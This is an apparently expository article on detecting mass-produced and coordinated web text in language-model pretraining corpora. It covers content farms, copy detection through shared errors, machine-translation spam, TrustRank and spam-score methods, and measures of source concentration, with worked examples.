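Checking where pages are hosted can reveal mass-produced text that duplicate searches miss. Šuppa and colleagues gave a language model read-only search tools for the 26.5 million documents in Slovak FineWeb-2 and asked it to find defects, without describing any. In each of three runs, the model found a machine-generated content farm on addresses ending in firebaseapp.com or web.app, which are free hosting services. Each run cost less than $3. The farm had 1,408,437 documents, or 5.3% of the corpus, spread across 2,851 hosts. Each host had only about 500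 documents on average, so the farm would not have appeared on a list of the biggest sites.

The farm was nearly absent before 2022 but made up 38.7% of the documents from one crawl in 2023. It had passed the corpus's filters, and 86.6% of it would have passed stricter ones. Documents with at least 100 near-copies made up 0.23% of the corpus, so they could account for at most about 4% of the farm. A Slovak speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled documents (74%) to be defective, compared with 8% of a random control group. The rest may include pages from ordinary sites on the same hosting services, so a page's address alone does not prove that it belongs to the farm.

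Bergmanis and colleagues used a cruder rule and removed sources with more than four subdomains, which they say typically contain spam. The rule needs no investigation, but it could also remove universities and blogging services.

### Shared errors as evidence of copying

Two sites can agree because both are right, but they are much less likely to make the same unusual mistake independently. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses this difference to detect copying between databases. Its method compares the answers that two sources give to the same factual questions and calculates how much more likely those answers are if one source copied from the other than if the two are independent.

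In a test on real data, Dong and colleagues assumed that each source is wrong 20% of the time, every question has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. The calculation below uses these assumptions for one question.

- If the sources are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If one copies from the other, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768, or 1.2 times as high.
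- If the sources are independent, the chance that both give the same wrong answer is 0.2 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.0004. If one copies from the other, it is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.0004 = 0.16008, or 400 times as high.

A different answer divides the odds of copying by five. The table applies these factors to ten questions, starting from a 20% chance that two sites are dependent.

| Same right answer | Same wrong answer | Different answers | Probability of copying |
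|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 61% |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 4% |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 93% |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | Over 99.99% |

The factor of 400 assumes that mistakes are scattered among many possible answers. With only two equally likely wrong answers, the factor drops to about 8. A shared misspelled name or impossible date is therefore good evidence of copying, unlike a popular misconception.

Dong and colleagues alternate between estimating which answers are true and which sources copy, until the results settle. Each estimate depends on the other, because detecting copying requires knowing which answers are true, and copied answers can make a false one look popular. In one example, two sources agree about the employers of three out of five researchers, and the program first estimates an 87% chance of dependence. The estimate falls to 18% once the program identifies all three shared answers as correct.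 Three other sources share false answers, and their estimates stay at 97% or more.

A test of the method used lists of authors from 877 online bookshops. Of 2,916 pairs of shops with at least ten books in common, the program marked 508 as probably dependent, but the test did not check whether the shops in those pairs had really copied from each other. Taking the most common list for each book gave the right authors for 71 of 100 books, checked against the book covers, and the best version of the method raised this to 89.

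Using this on a web corpus requires a person or a language model to extract comparable claims from the pages first. The comparisons are also slow. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that copy detection can make the search for true answers 10 to 100 times slower. MinHash or a topic search can reduce the corpus to a few hundred sites before the auditor extracts any claims.

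Shared errors show that sources are dependent, but not that anyone coordinated them. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy, both of which spread from source to source. Two portals that translate the same TASS article with the same program may also garble a name in the same way, even if neither has seen the other's page. They still do not count as two independent sources, because both depend on TASS.

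### The same text in many languages

Translation hides copying from MinHash, but a text that appears in many languages can be suspicious for that reason. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for sentences with the same meaning across 90 languages. They used an existing collection of sentence pairs, matched across languages using embeddings, from 32 Common Crawl snapshots taken between December 2017 and February 2020. They joined the pairs into groups, so that an English sentence with Spanish and Portuguese translations formed a group of three.

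The result was 6.4 billion distinct sentences in 2.2 billion groups, and 57.1% of the sentences belonged to groups covering three or more languages. That percentage is a share of the sentences with at least one translation, not of the whole web. Such sentences made up 9.4% of all English sentences and 17.5% of French ones.

Sentences that appeared in many languages also tended to have worse translations. On an automatic quality scale, translation pairs averaged 74.5 when the sentence appeared in two languages and 68.3 when it appeared in eight or more. From this and other evidence, Thompson and colleagues concluded that machines had produced most of the widely translated text. They found more of it in languages with little text online, where it made up a large share of the total.

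The researchers also had linguists classify 10,000 English sentences by subject. Conversation and opinion accounted for 22.5% of sentences with one translation and 40.1% of those in eight or more languages. When the team searched the web for 100 of the widely translated sentences, most came from low-quality articles, such as tips for new boat owners. The researchers think publishers wrote these articles in English and translated them in bulk for advertising revenue.

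The study compared isolated sentences and did not identify who published them, so it found mass production but not coordination. Short sentences such as "Be careful about your choices" can also match by chance. An auditor should therefore compare whole documents and check whether the same sites repeatedly publish translations of each other's pages. Such a search would probably find the Pravda portals.

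Suspected machine translation is hard to confirm. Oepen and colleagues later asked fluent speakers to mark "unnatural" text in HPLT 3.0, including search-engine word lists and obvious machine translation. They estimated its share at 24% to 30% in Czech and 4% to 9% in Slovak. But one Czech reader marked 34% of documents and another only 1%, so differences between languages may partly be due to the choice of readers.

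Šuppa and colleagues had a similar problem with sites whose addresses began with "slo", which the model labelled a machine-translated farm in one run. The human reader found defects in only 7% of the sampled documents. That is a reason not to delete the sites as junk, but it doesn't rule out a common operator. The reader judged language and usefulness without seeing the addresses, so good translations from a coordinated network could also have passed.

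Machine translation detectors also need to be tested on translation systems absent from their training data. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) includes such a test for better-resourced languages, but not for Swahili and Afrikaans, where the training and test data use the same four translation systems. Scores in those two languages therefore cannot show how well a detector would work on a new system.

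Developers now also machine-translate text to train models. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, translated a high-quality English corpus into nine languages and found that the resulting 1.7 trillion tokens could contribute significantly to the quality of multilingual models. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, translated English text into 36 languages on a similar scale. The same text in dozens of languages is therefore no longer a sign of spam by itself, and an auditor should separate synthetic datasets from crawled pages before counting translations.

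### Legitimate repetition

News agencies are the most obvious source of false positives. Credit lines can identify their stories, but a site that credits the stories it reprints may still be coordinated. VIGINUM found, for example, that the French Pravda portal systematically listed its sources at the bottom of articles.

Checking how much of its content a site writes is more useful. A regional newspaper may take 300 of its 1,000 articles from an agency, while the Pravda portals produced nothing of their own. Comparing which agency stories two sites choose can also help reveal coordination. If an agency offers 3,000 stories and two newspapers each pick 300 at random, they will have about 30 in common. Real editors favour the same big events, so their overlap will be larger, but if two sites share 280 of their 300 stories, one person or program probably chose them for both.

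Companies pay distributors to place press releases, so identical copies can appear on sites with no common owner. The releases usually name the company and end with contact details. All the copies count as one source, the company. A site that publishes releases alongside its own reporting may be ordinary, but a cluster of anonymous sites that publish only releases is worth investigating.

Ministries, law firms and campaign groups can look connected because they quote the same laws, though they may disagree about everything else. Removing passages that match the official text before comparing sites fixes this. Scripture and encyclopedia articles need the same treatment, especially in small languages. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a manual inspection of data in more than 500 languages, which found that many of the corpora contained almost nothing but Bible or Wikipedia text. In HPLT 3.0, up to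 25 language datasets took more than half their documents from biblical websites, so churches could easily look like the largest coordinated network in a graph of those languages.

A mirror is a copy of a whole site at another address, often made for backup or to get around censorship. Its code may list the original as the preferred address, and many mirror operators openly state whose content they carry. An auditor can merge the two sites and count them once. Operators of covert networks also use mirrors, so merging corrects the number of sources but doesn't show whether the publisher is honest.

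### Text that language models rewrite

MinHash can miss copies with small changes in wording. If a model replaces a random 10% of the words in an article, about 59% of the five-word sequences survive and the Jaccard similarity between the two versions falls to 0.42. With 20 bands of five numbers, the program has only a 23% chance of comparing them. If the model replaces 20% of the words, the similarity falls to 0.20 and the chance to 0.6%. Real paraphrases also change the order of words and sentences, so the real figures are probably lower.

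Embeddings can still match such texts by meaning, but they also group independent reports of the same event. Factual claims may be more useful, since about two-thirds of the product claims survived paraphrasing in a test by Graf and colleagues. If false details survive at a similar rate, Dong and colleagues' method could detect copying after the wording has changed. Nobody appears to have measured this on a propaganda network.

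An operator could respond by giving each site more material of its own. Dong and colleagues simulated this with 25 honest sources and a group of falsifiers who all gave the same wrong answer to one question. When the falsifiers copied 80% of their other answers from a leader and made up the rest, it took about 500 of them to make the program accept the false answer. When they copied only half of their other answers, they looked independent and six were enough. An operator with a language model can produce the extra material cheaply, though the sites may still share a server, a favicon or an analytics account.

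## Scoring sites and pages with methods from search-spam detection

Shared text, templates and servers can show that sites belong together, but an auditor may still have thousands of sites to check and time to read only a few hundred. Search engines have had the same problem since spammers began to target them. Researchers responded with two kinds of score, one based on links between sites and the other on a page's contents. Either can help an auditor decide what to read first, although neither was designed to find propaganda.

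### Trust that spreads through links

Most link-based scores build on PageRank, an algorithm that ranks a site highly when other highly ranked sites link to it. Spammers exploit this by making thousands of junk pages that all link to one target. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed a version that starts from sites a person has checked. It assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, since people who write useful pages have little reason to recommend pages built to fool a search engine. Spammers, however, often link to good pages to look respectable.

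The checked sites form the seed set. Each good seed gets an equal share of one unit of trust, and the algorithm then repeats the following calculation until the scores settle:

**t** = α*T***t** + (1 − α)**d**.

Here **t** is the list of trust scores, and *T* is a table that divides each site's score equally among the sites it links to. The list **d** contains the seeds' starting shares, with zero for every other site. The decay factor α is usually 0.85, so in each round 85% of a site's trust flows through its links and the seeds receive the other 15%. Trust therefore weakens with distance from the seeds, and a site with hundreds of links passes very little trust to each linked site. PageRank uses the same equation but gives every site an equal share in **d**.

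An invented web of five sites shows how this works. A library, the only seed, links to a newspaper. The newspaper links back to the library and also to portal A, which a reporter mistook for a local news site. Portal A links to portal B, which has no outgoing links. A blog links to the newspaper but has no incoming links.

In the first round, the library passes 0.85 to the newspaper and receives 0.15 as the seed. In the second, the newspaper splits 85% of its 0.85 between the library and portal A, about 0.361 each, and the library again receives 0.15 as the seed.

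| Site | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Library (seed) | 1 | 0.150 | 0.511 | 0.235 |
| Newspaper | 0 | 0.850 | 0.128 | 0.200 |
| Portal A | 0 | 0 | 0.361 | 0.085 |
| Portal B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.072 |
| Blog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final scores add up to less than 1 because portal B has no outgoing links to pass its trust on. The library and the newspaper correctly rank highest, but one careless link has put both portals ahead of an honest blog. The seven-page example from Gyöngyi and colleagues had similar errors. A good page with no incoming links scored 0, while a bad page with a link from a good one scored 0.13, slightly more than one of the good pages.

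Seeds are most useful if their trust can reach many other sites. The researchers looked for such sites by running PageRank with every link reversed, which gives a site a high score if it links to many sites that also link to many others. They also considered sites with high ordinary PageRank, but the reversed version did slightly better on artificial web graphs.

### The test on 31 million sites

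Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on everything the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003. They grouped several billion pages into 31,003,946 sites and examined the 25,000 that ranked highest when PageRank was computed with links reversed. Many were spam sites that ranked high because they had copied the entire Open Directory, a large list of websites, and so had a huge number of outgoing links. The researchers removed the sites that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. They checked the top 1,250 by hand and kept 178 as seeds, each clearly controlled by an institution or company.

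To evaluate the scores, the researchers sorted all the sites by PageRank, divided them into 20 groups that each held 5% of the total PageRank, and drew 50 sites from each group. They could use 748 of these 1,000 sites, and 135 of those were spam. Almost 20% of the sites from the second-highest PageRank group were spam. When the researchers formed groups of the same sizes by TrustRank instead, the top five groups had virtually no spam.

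The score was much less useful further down. Keeping only the top ten TrustRank groups would have raised the share of good sites in the sample from 82% to 86%, while losing 45% of the good sites. Another problem was that 13,197,046 sites (43% of the total) had no incoming links, so their TrustRank was zero whether they were good or bad. Gyöngyi and colleagues considered this acceptable for a search engine, because such sites rank low anyway. But in a corpus audit, an obscure local site may be one of only three independent sources on a topic, and its lack of links is no reason to distrust it.

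The choice of seeds can also bias the scores. Gyöngyi could not evaluate 43 of the sampled sites, mostly East Asian ones, because he had no English translation. Wu, Goel and Davison (2006), in *Topical TrustRank*, showed that TrustRank favours larger communities. They proposed dividing the seeds by topic, calculating separate scores for each topic and then combining them. In an audit of Lithuanian election coverage, seeds that were mostly American universities would probably give regional newspapers very little trust. Choosing seeds separately for each language and broad subject would be better.

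### Distrust and spam mass

Anti-TrustRank, which Krishnan and Raj proposed in 2006, starts from known bad sites and spreads distrust backwards along links. Elsayed, Asadi and colleagues explain in *UMD and USC/ISI* (2010) that a page linking to spam is suspect because good pages are unlikely to do so. Wu, Goel and Davison found that combining trust and distrust was more effective than using trust alone. Their formula multiplies the trust and distrust scores by chosen weights, then subtracts the weighted distrust from the weighted trust.

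Suppose the auditor already knows that portal B is part of a covert network. With portal B as the only bad seed, the same decay factor and equal weights, the five invented sites have these scores:

| Site | Trust | Distrust | Trust minus distrust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Library | 0.235 | 0.072 | 0.163 |
| Newspaper | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.030 |
| Portal A | 0.085 | 0.128 | −0.043 |
| Blog | 0 | 0.072 | −0.072 |
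| Portal B | 0.072 | 0.150 | −0.078 |

The method correctly makes portal A suspect. But the newspaper has more distrust than portal B, even though portal B is the known bad site, and the blog ranks below portal A only because it links to the newspaper. A web of five sites exaggerates these errors, but large webs can have them too. Linking to a thousand honest sites doesn't cancel the distrust a newspaper gets from linking to one bad site. Fact-checkers are especially at risk because they often link to the false stories they are correcting.

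Spam mass is the part of a site's PageRank that doesn't come from trusted sites. If *p* is the site's PageRank and *p*⁺ is the part that originates from trusted sites, directly or through other sites, the relative spam mass is

(*p* − *p*⁺) / *p*.

The next table treats both the library and the newspaper as trusted.

| Site | PageRank | Part from trusted sites | Relative spam mass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
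| Library | 0.084 | 0.067 | 20% |
| Newspaper | 0.127 | 0.087 | 31% |
| Portal A | 0.084 | 0.037 | 56% |
| Portal B | 0.101 | 0.031 | 69% |
| Blog | 0.030 | 0 | 100% |

The library and portal A have the same PageRank but clearly different spam mass. The blog has the highest spam mass of all because its only PageRank is the small score every site gets automatically, and none of that comes from a trusted site. An auditor should therefore apply the measure only to sites with a high PageRank, where a large part that trusted sites don't account for needs an explanation. The list of trusted sites must also be fairly complete, because omitting an honest site raises the spam mass of the sites it links to.

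Zhou and Pei (2009), in *Link Spam Target Detection Using Page Farms*, examine the same question one page at a time. A page's "farm" is the smallest set of other pages that supplies a chosen share of its PageRank. The exact set is very hard to compute, so they use a quick approximation that doesn't require the whole web graph. A page is suspect if its farm is close to the most efficient arrangement for raising its rank. They report better precision and recall than spam mass on a public collection of labelled sites. The method could suit an auditor who has already narrowed a topic to a few hundred sites, but only if the operator has tried to raise the rank of particular pages.

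### Statistical outliers and the Waterloo spam scores

Besides links, unusual statistics can be evidence of spam, since they are common in pages generated by a program. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork used statistical analysis to find such pages in *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (2004). The general method is to measure a property across many pages or sites and examine the outliers. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe an obvious case, in which thousands of host names that list camera products resolve to the same IP address.

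An auditor can look for outliers within a topic. If the pages about an election range from 50 to 5,000 words, but 400 pages on different sites all have between 212 and 216 words, a program may have generated those 400 from a template. Election officials might also have published a short page in the same format for every polling station, so someone has to read a few of the pages to check.

A classifier can combine thousands of weak clues of this kind. The best-known example for a large web collection is the set of spam scores from the University of Waterloo, described in *Efficient and effective spam filtering and re-ranking for large web datasets* (Cormack, Smucker and Clarke, 2011). The scores cover the English half of ClueWeb09, a research collection of about a billion pages from early 2009. Groups in the annual Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) were using the collection to compare search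 systems, and their results were poor. One group checked 756 of its top results and found that 81% were spam or junk.

The Waterloo researchers trained three classifiers, each on different examples:

- *UK2006* used 767 spam pages and 7,474 other pages from an older collection of British websites, in which volunteers had already labelled the sites.
- *Britney* used the top ten results for each of 1,000 popular searches from 2008, such as "britney spears". The researchers labelled all of these results as spam without looking at them, because spammers target popular searches. For good examples, they took 10,000 pages listed in the Open Directory.
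- *Group X* used the 756 search results that the group had checked by hand, which took two hours and 20 minutes.

The classifiers record which sequences of four consecutive bytes appear in a page, and do not analyse its words or links. One byte is one English letter, space or punctuation mark, so the phrase "cheap pills" has eight of these sequences, from "chea" to "ills". Each sequence has a weight, and the page's score is the sum of the weights for the sequences it contains.

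All the weights start at zero, which corresponds to a 50% chance that any page is spam. After each training example, the program changes the weight of every sequence on the page by

0.002 × (*y* − *q*),

where *y* is 1 for spam and 0 for other pages, and *q* is the probability of spam that the program has just estimated. The first spam page therefore raises each of its sequences by 0.002 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.001. If the program later sees a spam page that it already rates at 99%, the weights barely move. This method is called logistic regression. The score is the logarithm of the estimated odds, so a score of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1 that the page is spam.

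A fourth version, *Fusion*, averages the other three scores. The researchers tested all four on pages that another group had judged. In the full English collection, Fusion would give a random spam page a worse score than a random non-spam page 95% of the time, compared with 94% for UK2006, 92% for Group X and 88% for Britney. Scoring half a billion pages took about 48 hours on an ordinary computer.

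The published scores are percentiles, and a lower score means a page is more likely to be spam. A score of 12 means that about 12% of the collection looks more like spam than the page does. In *Waterloo Spam Rankings for the ClueWeb09 Dataset*, Cormack recommends labeling every page that scores below 70 as spam if a simple label is needed.

Using the scores to reorder the results of the 37 TREC submissions that searched the full English collection raised the average share of relevant pages in the top 30 from 25.7% to 39.5%. In the weakest submission, a basic search from the researchers' own university, removing pages that scored below 70 raised the share of relevant pages in the top ten from 8.4% to 44.2%, higher than any submission had achieved without the filter. One submission got slightly worse because it returned only Wikipedia pages and had no spam to remove.

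### Where the scores failed

Gallagher, Mackenzie and Culpepper (2018), in *Revisiting Spam Filtering in Web Search*, tested the common practice of removing pages that score below a threshold. They used 50-million-page subsets of ClueWeb09 and ClueWeb12 and three sets of search topics. The table shows the results for the stronger of their two search methods when pages scoring below 70 were removed. Quality is measured by NDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant pages appear near the top. The last two columns show how many topics changed in quality by more than 10%.

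| Collection and topics | Quality without filter | Quality with filter | Topics improved | Topics harmed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ClueWeb09, TREC | 0.184 | 0.250 | 110 | 41 |
| ClueWeb12, NTCIR-13 | 0.469 | 0.406 | 32 | 51 |
| ClueWeb12, UQV100 | 0.229 | 0.168 | 28 | 56 |

The filter harmed 41 topics even in the collection where it helped on average. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that the difference came from how the subsets were made. The 2009 subset was the first 50 million English pages that the crawler collected, including much of Wikipedia, so high-scoring pages were common. The 2012 subset contained every 14th page, so its scores were spread evenly. The researchers advise against using the scores to delete pages from either collection.

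A percentile cut-off is risky for training data because it removes a fixed share of the collection it was calculated on, regardless of how much of that collection is spam. If 10% of a corpus is spam, deleting the worst-scoring 70% removes at least two-thirds of the good pages. The damage may also be uneven across topics, and losing good pages does the most harm to topics with few independent sources. Gallagher and colleagues got better results when they used the score as one of several factors in ranking. This still harmed more topics than it helped in the 2012 collection, but it harmed far fewer than the cut-off did. An auditor can similarly use a spam score to choose which pages to read without deleting any.

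TREC also held a competition in 2010 to rank the ClueWeb09 pages by spam, with the Waterloo scores as the baseline. Elsayed and colleagues entered a link-based method that subtracted Anti-TrustRank from TrustRank. They had too many pages to choose seeds by hand, so they chose them using the Waterloo scores. In one version, pages scoring 70 or more were good seeds and those scoring 30 or less were bad seeds. The other used stricter limits of 90 and 10.

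The test set had 16,956 good pages and 645 spam pages. The first version of the link-based method ranked a random spam page above a random good page 21.5% of the time, and the second version did so 19.4% of the time. With the unaltered Waterloo scores, this error occurred 13.6% of the time. Cormack and colleagues report that no group in the competition beat the baseline.

This is weaker evidence against link-based methods than it appears, because the seeds came from the same scores that the method was meant to improve on. Any page the classifier had misjudged could spread its error to other pages. Elsayed and colleagues also built a search system that selected the most useful of 45 features. The six it kept included both the Waterloo score and Anti-TrustRank, which suggests that links added information the classifier had missed. A fairer test would use seeds that people had checked independently.

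### Winning a rank and entering a corpus

Search spammers concentrate links on a few target pages because few people look past the first page of results, and a page ranked 50th gets almost no visitors. Pages in a training corpus don't compete for rank, so once a crawler has collected them and the filters have kept them, the thousandth page on a topic can contribute as much text as the first.

Someone who wants to fill a corpus therefore has little reason to build a link farm. A network could publish 10,000 articles across a hundred sites and give each site just enough incoming links for the crawler to find it. None of those sites would have a high PageRank, so spam mass would not flag them. TrustRank would give most of them low scores, but it would also give low scores to thousands of legitimate small sites.

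Links still have some effect on what gets crawled, because Common Crawl takes more pages from well-connected domains. Link scores could help explain why a crawl contains one portal and not another. They are much less useful for estimating how much of a portal's text remains in the finished corpus, because the filters applied after crawling are mostly based on the text.

Propaganda networks can also get links from trusted sites, as the Pravda network did from Wikipedia. If Wikipedia is a seed, those citations pass trust to the network, as the newspaper did in the invented example. Gyöngyi and colleagues similarly warned that spammers can get links by posting them on unmoderated message boards, or by offering a useful resource so that people will link to a site that also promotes spam.

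State media are an even bigger problem for TrustRank. Each of the 178 seeds had to be controlled by an identifiable institution or company, and the TASS and Xinhua news agencies would easily pass that test. This requirement is good for avoiding anonymous spam, but it does not measure independence. An auditor looking for Russian state-coordinated text should exclude Russian state outlets from the good seeds, along with private sites that routinely republish them.

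Content classifiers have trouble with propaganda for a different reason. The Waterloo definition of spam covers pages that are unlikely to be relevant to any search that might reasonably return them, and it is deliberately independent of the author's intentions. A fluent article claiming that the Pentagon runs secret laboratories in Armenia is highly relevant to a search for such laboratories, so it isn't spam by this definition, and a good score from a classifier is correct.

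### What quality filters measure

Quality filters for pretraining data are more like the Waterloo classifier than TrustRank, because they assess the text itself. A high score means the text resembles the developer's preferred examples, such as EleutherAI's pages linked from Reddit, or meets a chosen standard, such as educational value in FineWeb-Edu.

A score calculated from text alone cannot distinguish between two publishers of the same text. If a covert portal copies an article from an independent newspaper word for word, both copies get the same score. The score would also stay the same if the portal secretly controlled the newspaper. Using Reddit votes to choose the training examples doesn't change this, because the finished classifier has no information about who would vote for a new page.

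Quality scores can still depend indirectly on the publisher. A network that relies on bad machine translation will probably score worse than a professional newspaper, while a well-funded state agency may score better than a volunteer's blog. Filtering by quality can therefore increase or reduce a network's share of a topic. Some poor text also gets through, as the Slovak content farm did.

A filter's effect on a broad subject does not show how it affects a particular source. The DCLM filter raised the share of politics in Wettig and colleagues' corpus, but the increase could have come from good political reporting, propaganda that imitates it, or both. To find out, an auditor would have to identify the publishers and compare their shares before and after filtering.

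### Adapting the scores to an audit

To compute link-based scores, the auditor first has to build a graph of sites from the links in Common Crawl's raw HTML. Several links from one site to another should count as one, as Gyöngyi and colleagues counted them, or a portal that repeats a link on every page will have too much influence. Links that appear automatically, such as a hosting company's credit at the bottom of a page, should not count as recommendations.

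Anti-TrustRank is probably the more useful of the two scores when the auditor already has a list of a network's domains. The auditor can use those domains as seeds to find other sites that link to them, some of which may be portals that investigators have missed. The results will also include fact-checkers, researchers and Wikipedia, so the auditor should check why each site links to the network before calling it suspect. Sites that share no links with the network will not appear.

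An auditor can also train a classifier to recognize the style of a known network instead of ordinary spam. The positive examples would be the network's articles, and the negative examples should be independent articles on the same subjects and in the same languages. Otherwise, the classifier may flag any page that mentions a subject such as Crimea, including the independent reporting that the auditor most needs to keep.

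The Waterloo method for collecting examples automatically could help here, but only for searches that return mostly propaganda. The method labelled every result for a popular search as spam, which worked because most of the results were spam. An auditor could similarly search for a phrase that only the network uses and label every result as propaganda. Once journalists write about the phrase, however, the results will include their corrections, and the classifier would be trained to label corrections as propaganda.

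The four-byte sequences also need adjusting for languages other than English. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for web text, a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three, so four bytes cover only two Russian letters, or one Chinese character and part of another. That is too little to capture much style. Longer sequences, or sequences of characters instead of bytes, would suit these languages better.

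The Waterloo classifiers also took as input the technical headers that came with each page, which can include the name of the server software. Including the headers could help identify sites with the same operator, but it could also lead the classifier to flag every customer of one hosting company. A sensible precaution is to train one version with the headers and one without, then read the pages that the two classify differently.

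## Deciding whether a topic is dominated

To decide whether a topic is dominated, an auditor has to turn a list of suspect pages and sites into figures for the whole topic, allow for the detector's mistakes and choose a cut-off. Four measures are useful here, illustrated below with an invented topic.

Suppose a corpus has 5,000 documents of equal length about a disputed dam. A network of forty sites published 3,000 of them, 75 per site, and twenty independent sites published 100 each. Each network site supplies 1.5% of the text, and each independent site supplies 2%. For now, assume the auditor has identified every network page correctly.

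| Measure | Formula | Result for the dam | Origin |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Share of flagged documents | Flagged documents / all documents on the topic | 60% | Published corpus audits |
| Ratio to the baseline rate | Topic's flagged share / baseline rate | 200 | Published corpus audits |
| Effective number of independent sources | 1 / sum of squared shares | 2.7 | Competition policy |
| Change over time | Flagged share in successive crawls | From 20% to 60% | Published corpus audits |

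### Share and ratio

The share depends on which pages the auditor counts in the total. Li and colleagues divided state media pages by all pages in each English crawl, but suggest that news pages alone would be a more appropriate total. An auditor studying the dam must similarly decide whether to count hotel listings and maps that mention it, since leaving them out raises the network's share.

The ratio divides the network's share of documents on the topic by its baseline share on ordinary subjects. In this example, the network supplies 60% of documents on the dam and 0.3% on ordinary subjects, so the ratio is 60 / 0.3 = 200. The highest ratio in the CulturaX audit by Waight and colleagues was nearly 15. A ratio is most useful when a detector flags some innocent text on every topic, because those errors raise the baseline too.

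Ratios from different audits are hard to compare, because a ratio can't exceed 100% divided by the baseline rate. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested software that screens text for harm. One program, Llama-Guard, flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans and 26.2% of those that mentioned people from other regions. The ratio is 3.7, close to the maximum of 3.8. With Waight and colleagues' baseline of 1.64%, a ratio of 3.7 would mean that only 6% of documents matched. Auditors should publish both the ratio and the share, because a high ratio can occur with a small share.

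### The effective number of sources

If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the sources' shares of a topic's text, the effective number of sources is

1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …).

Ten sources with equal shares give a result of 10, and the result falls as the shares become less equal. The sum in the formula is the chance that two randomly chosen pieces of text come from the same source.

Counting all sixty sites on the dam separately gives

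1 / (40 × 0.015² + 20 × 0.02²) = 1 / 0.017 ≈ 59.

Merging the network into one source gives

1 / (0.6² + 20 × 0.02²) = 1 / 0.368 ≈ 2.7.

The text is the same in both calculations, but the topic looks extremely diverse in one and heavily concentrated in the other. The result therefore depends on how many of the network's sites the auditor has connected.

| Network sites connected | Effective number of sources |
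|---:|---:|
| 0 | 58.8 |
| 20 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 4.7 |
| 40 | 2.7 |

Competition regulators use the same sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), to judge mergers. They usually express shares as percentages, so the index runs up to 10,000 and the effective number is 10,000 / HHI. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, calculated the index for web traffic to news sites in 77 countries. Grouping sites by owner made the typical market 1.3 times as concentrated as counting them separately. Carragher treated all outlets controlled by a state as having one owner, because counting them separately would exaggerate competition.

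Many audits do not group sites by owner. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that language models return a less diverse set of news sources than search engines do. It compared domains, so two sites with the same owner counted as two sources. No published audit of a pretraining corpus appears to have calculated the effective number of sources after merging coordinated sites.

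A low effective number does not prove manipulation. In Carragher's data, the United Kingdom has 215 owners and an HHI of 1,877, equivalent to 5.3 equal owners. Türkiye has only 26 owners but an effective number of 7.4. The British number is lower because the BBC alone has 40% of the country's traffic in the data. Similarly, if 60% of the text about the dam had come from an encyclopedia, the effective number would still be 2.7.

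The auditor should also publish the effective number calculated without the network, which is 20 for the dam. This shows that the topic has plenty of independent sources, but that the network has published more than they have. A topic with only one independent site would need a different response.

Measured concentration also depends on whether an auditor examines topics separately or together. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) reports an average HHI of 0.09 for individual news searches in Brazil, Britain and the United States, which is what about 11 sources with equal shares would produce. But the same few outlets appeared across many searches, so the combined results were much more concentrated. An auditor who checks the dam, the nearby bridge and the local election only as separate topics could miss a similar pattern.

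### Change over time

Two years earlier, the corpus had 600 network documents about the dam and 2,400 independent ones, so the network's share was 20%. Most of the rise to 60% came from the network's growth. If the independent sites had kept all their pages, the share would still have reached 56%. If the network had not grown, the loss of independent pages would have raised its share only to 23%.

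Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose for different reasons at different times. The share rose from about 40% to 60% in 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled and the number of independent pages stayed about the same. The later jump, after mid-2024, came mainly from the loss of independent pages. Filtering could offset growth in controlled pages, but replacing lost independent pages would require new sources or permission to crawl the old ones.

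Some apparent changes between crawls come from the detection method. Li and colleagues point out that their list contains outlets' current web addresses, so it may miss pages in older crawls if an outlet has since moved. This can create a false rise in later crawls, especially with covert networks that often replace their domains. The auditor should include old domains and use the same detector for every crawl.

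### Correcting for the detector's errors

A real detector misses some coordinated documents and flags some innocent ones. Its sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of coordinated documents it flags. Its specificity is the share of other documents it correctly leaves alone. If π is the true share of coordinated documents, the flagged share *p* should be

*p* = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

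Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

π = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 12% of the documents on a second topic. The estimated true share of coordinated documents is 0.10 / 0.68, or 14.7%. A topic of 10,000 documents would then contain 1,471 of them. The detector would catch 1,029 of these and wrongly flag 171 others, for a total of 1,200 flagged documents.

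If the same detector flags 2.1% of a third topic, the estimate is 0.001 / 0.68, or 0.15%. Only about 10 of the 210 flags per 10,000 documents would be correct. The estimate is also unreliable, because it would fall to zero if the specificity were 0.1 percentage points lower.

| Specificity | True share if 12% flagged | True share if 2.1% flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.97 | 13.4% | −1.3% |
| 0.98 | 14.7% | 0.15% |
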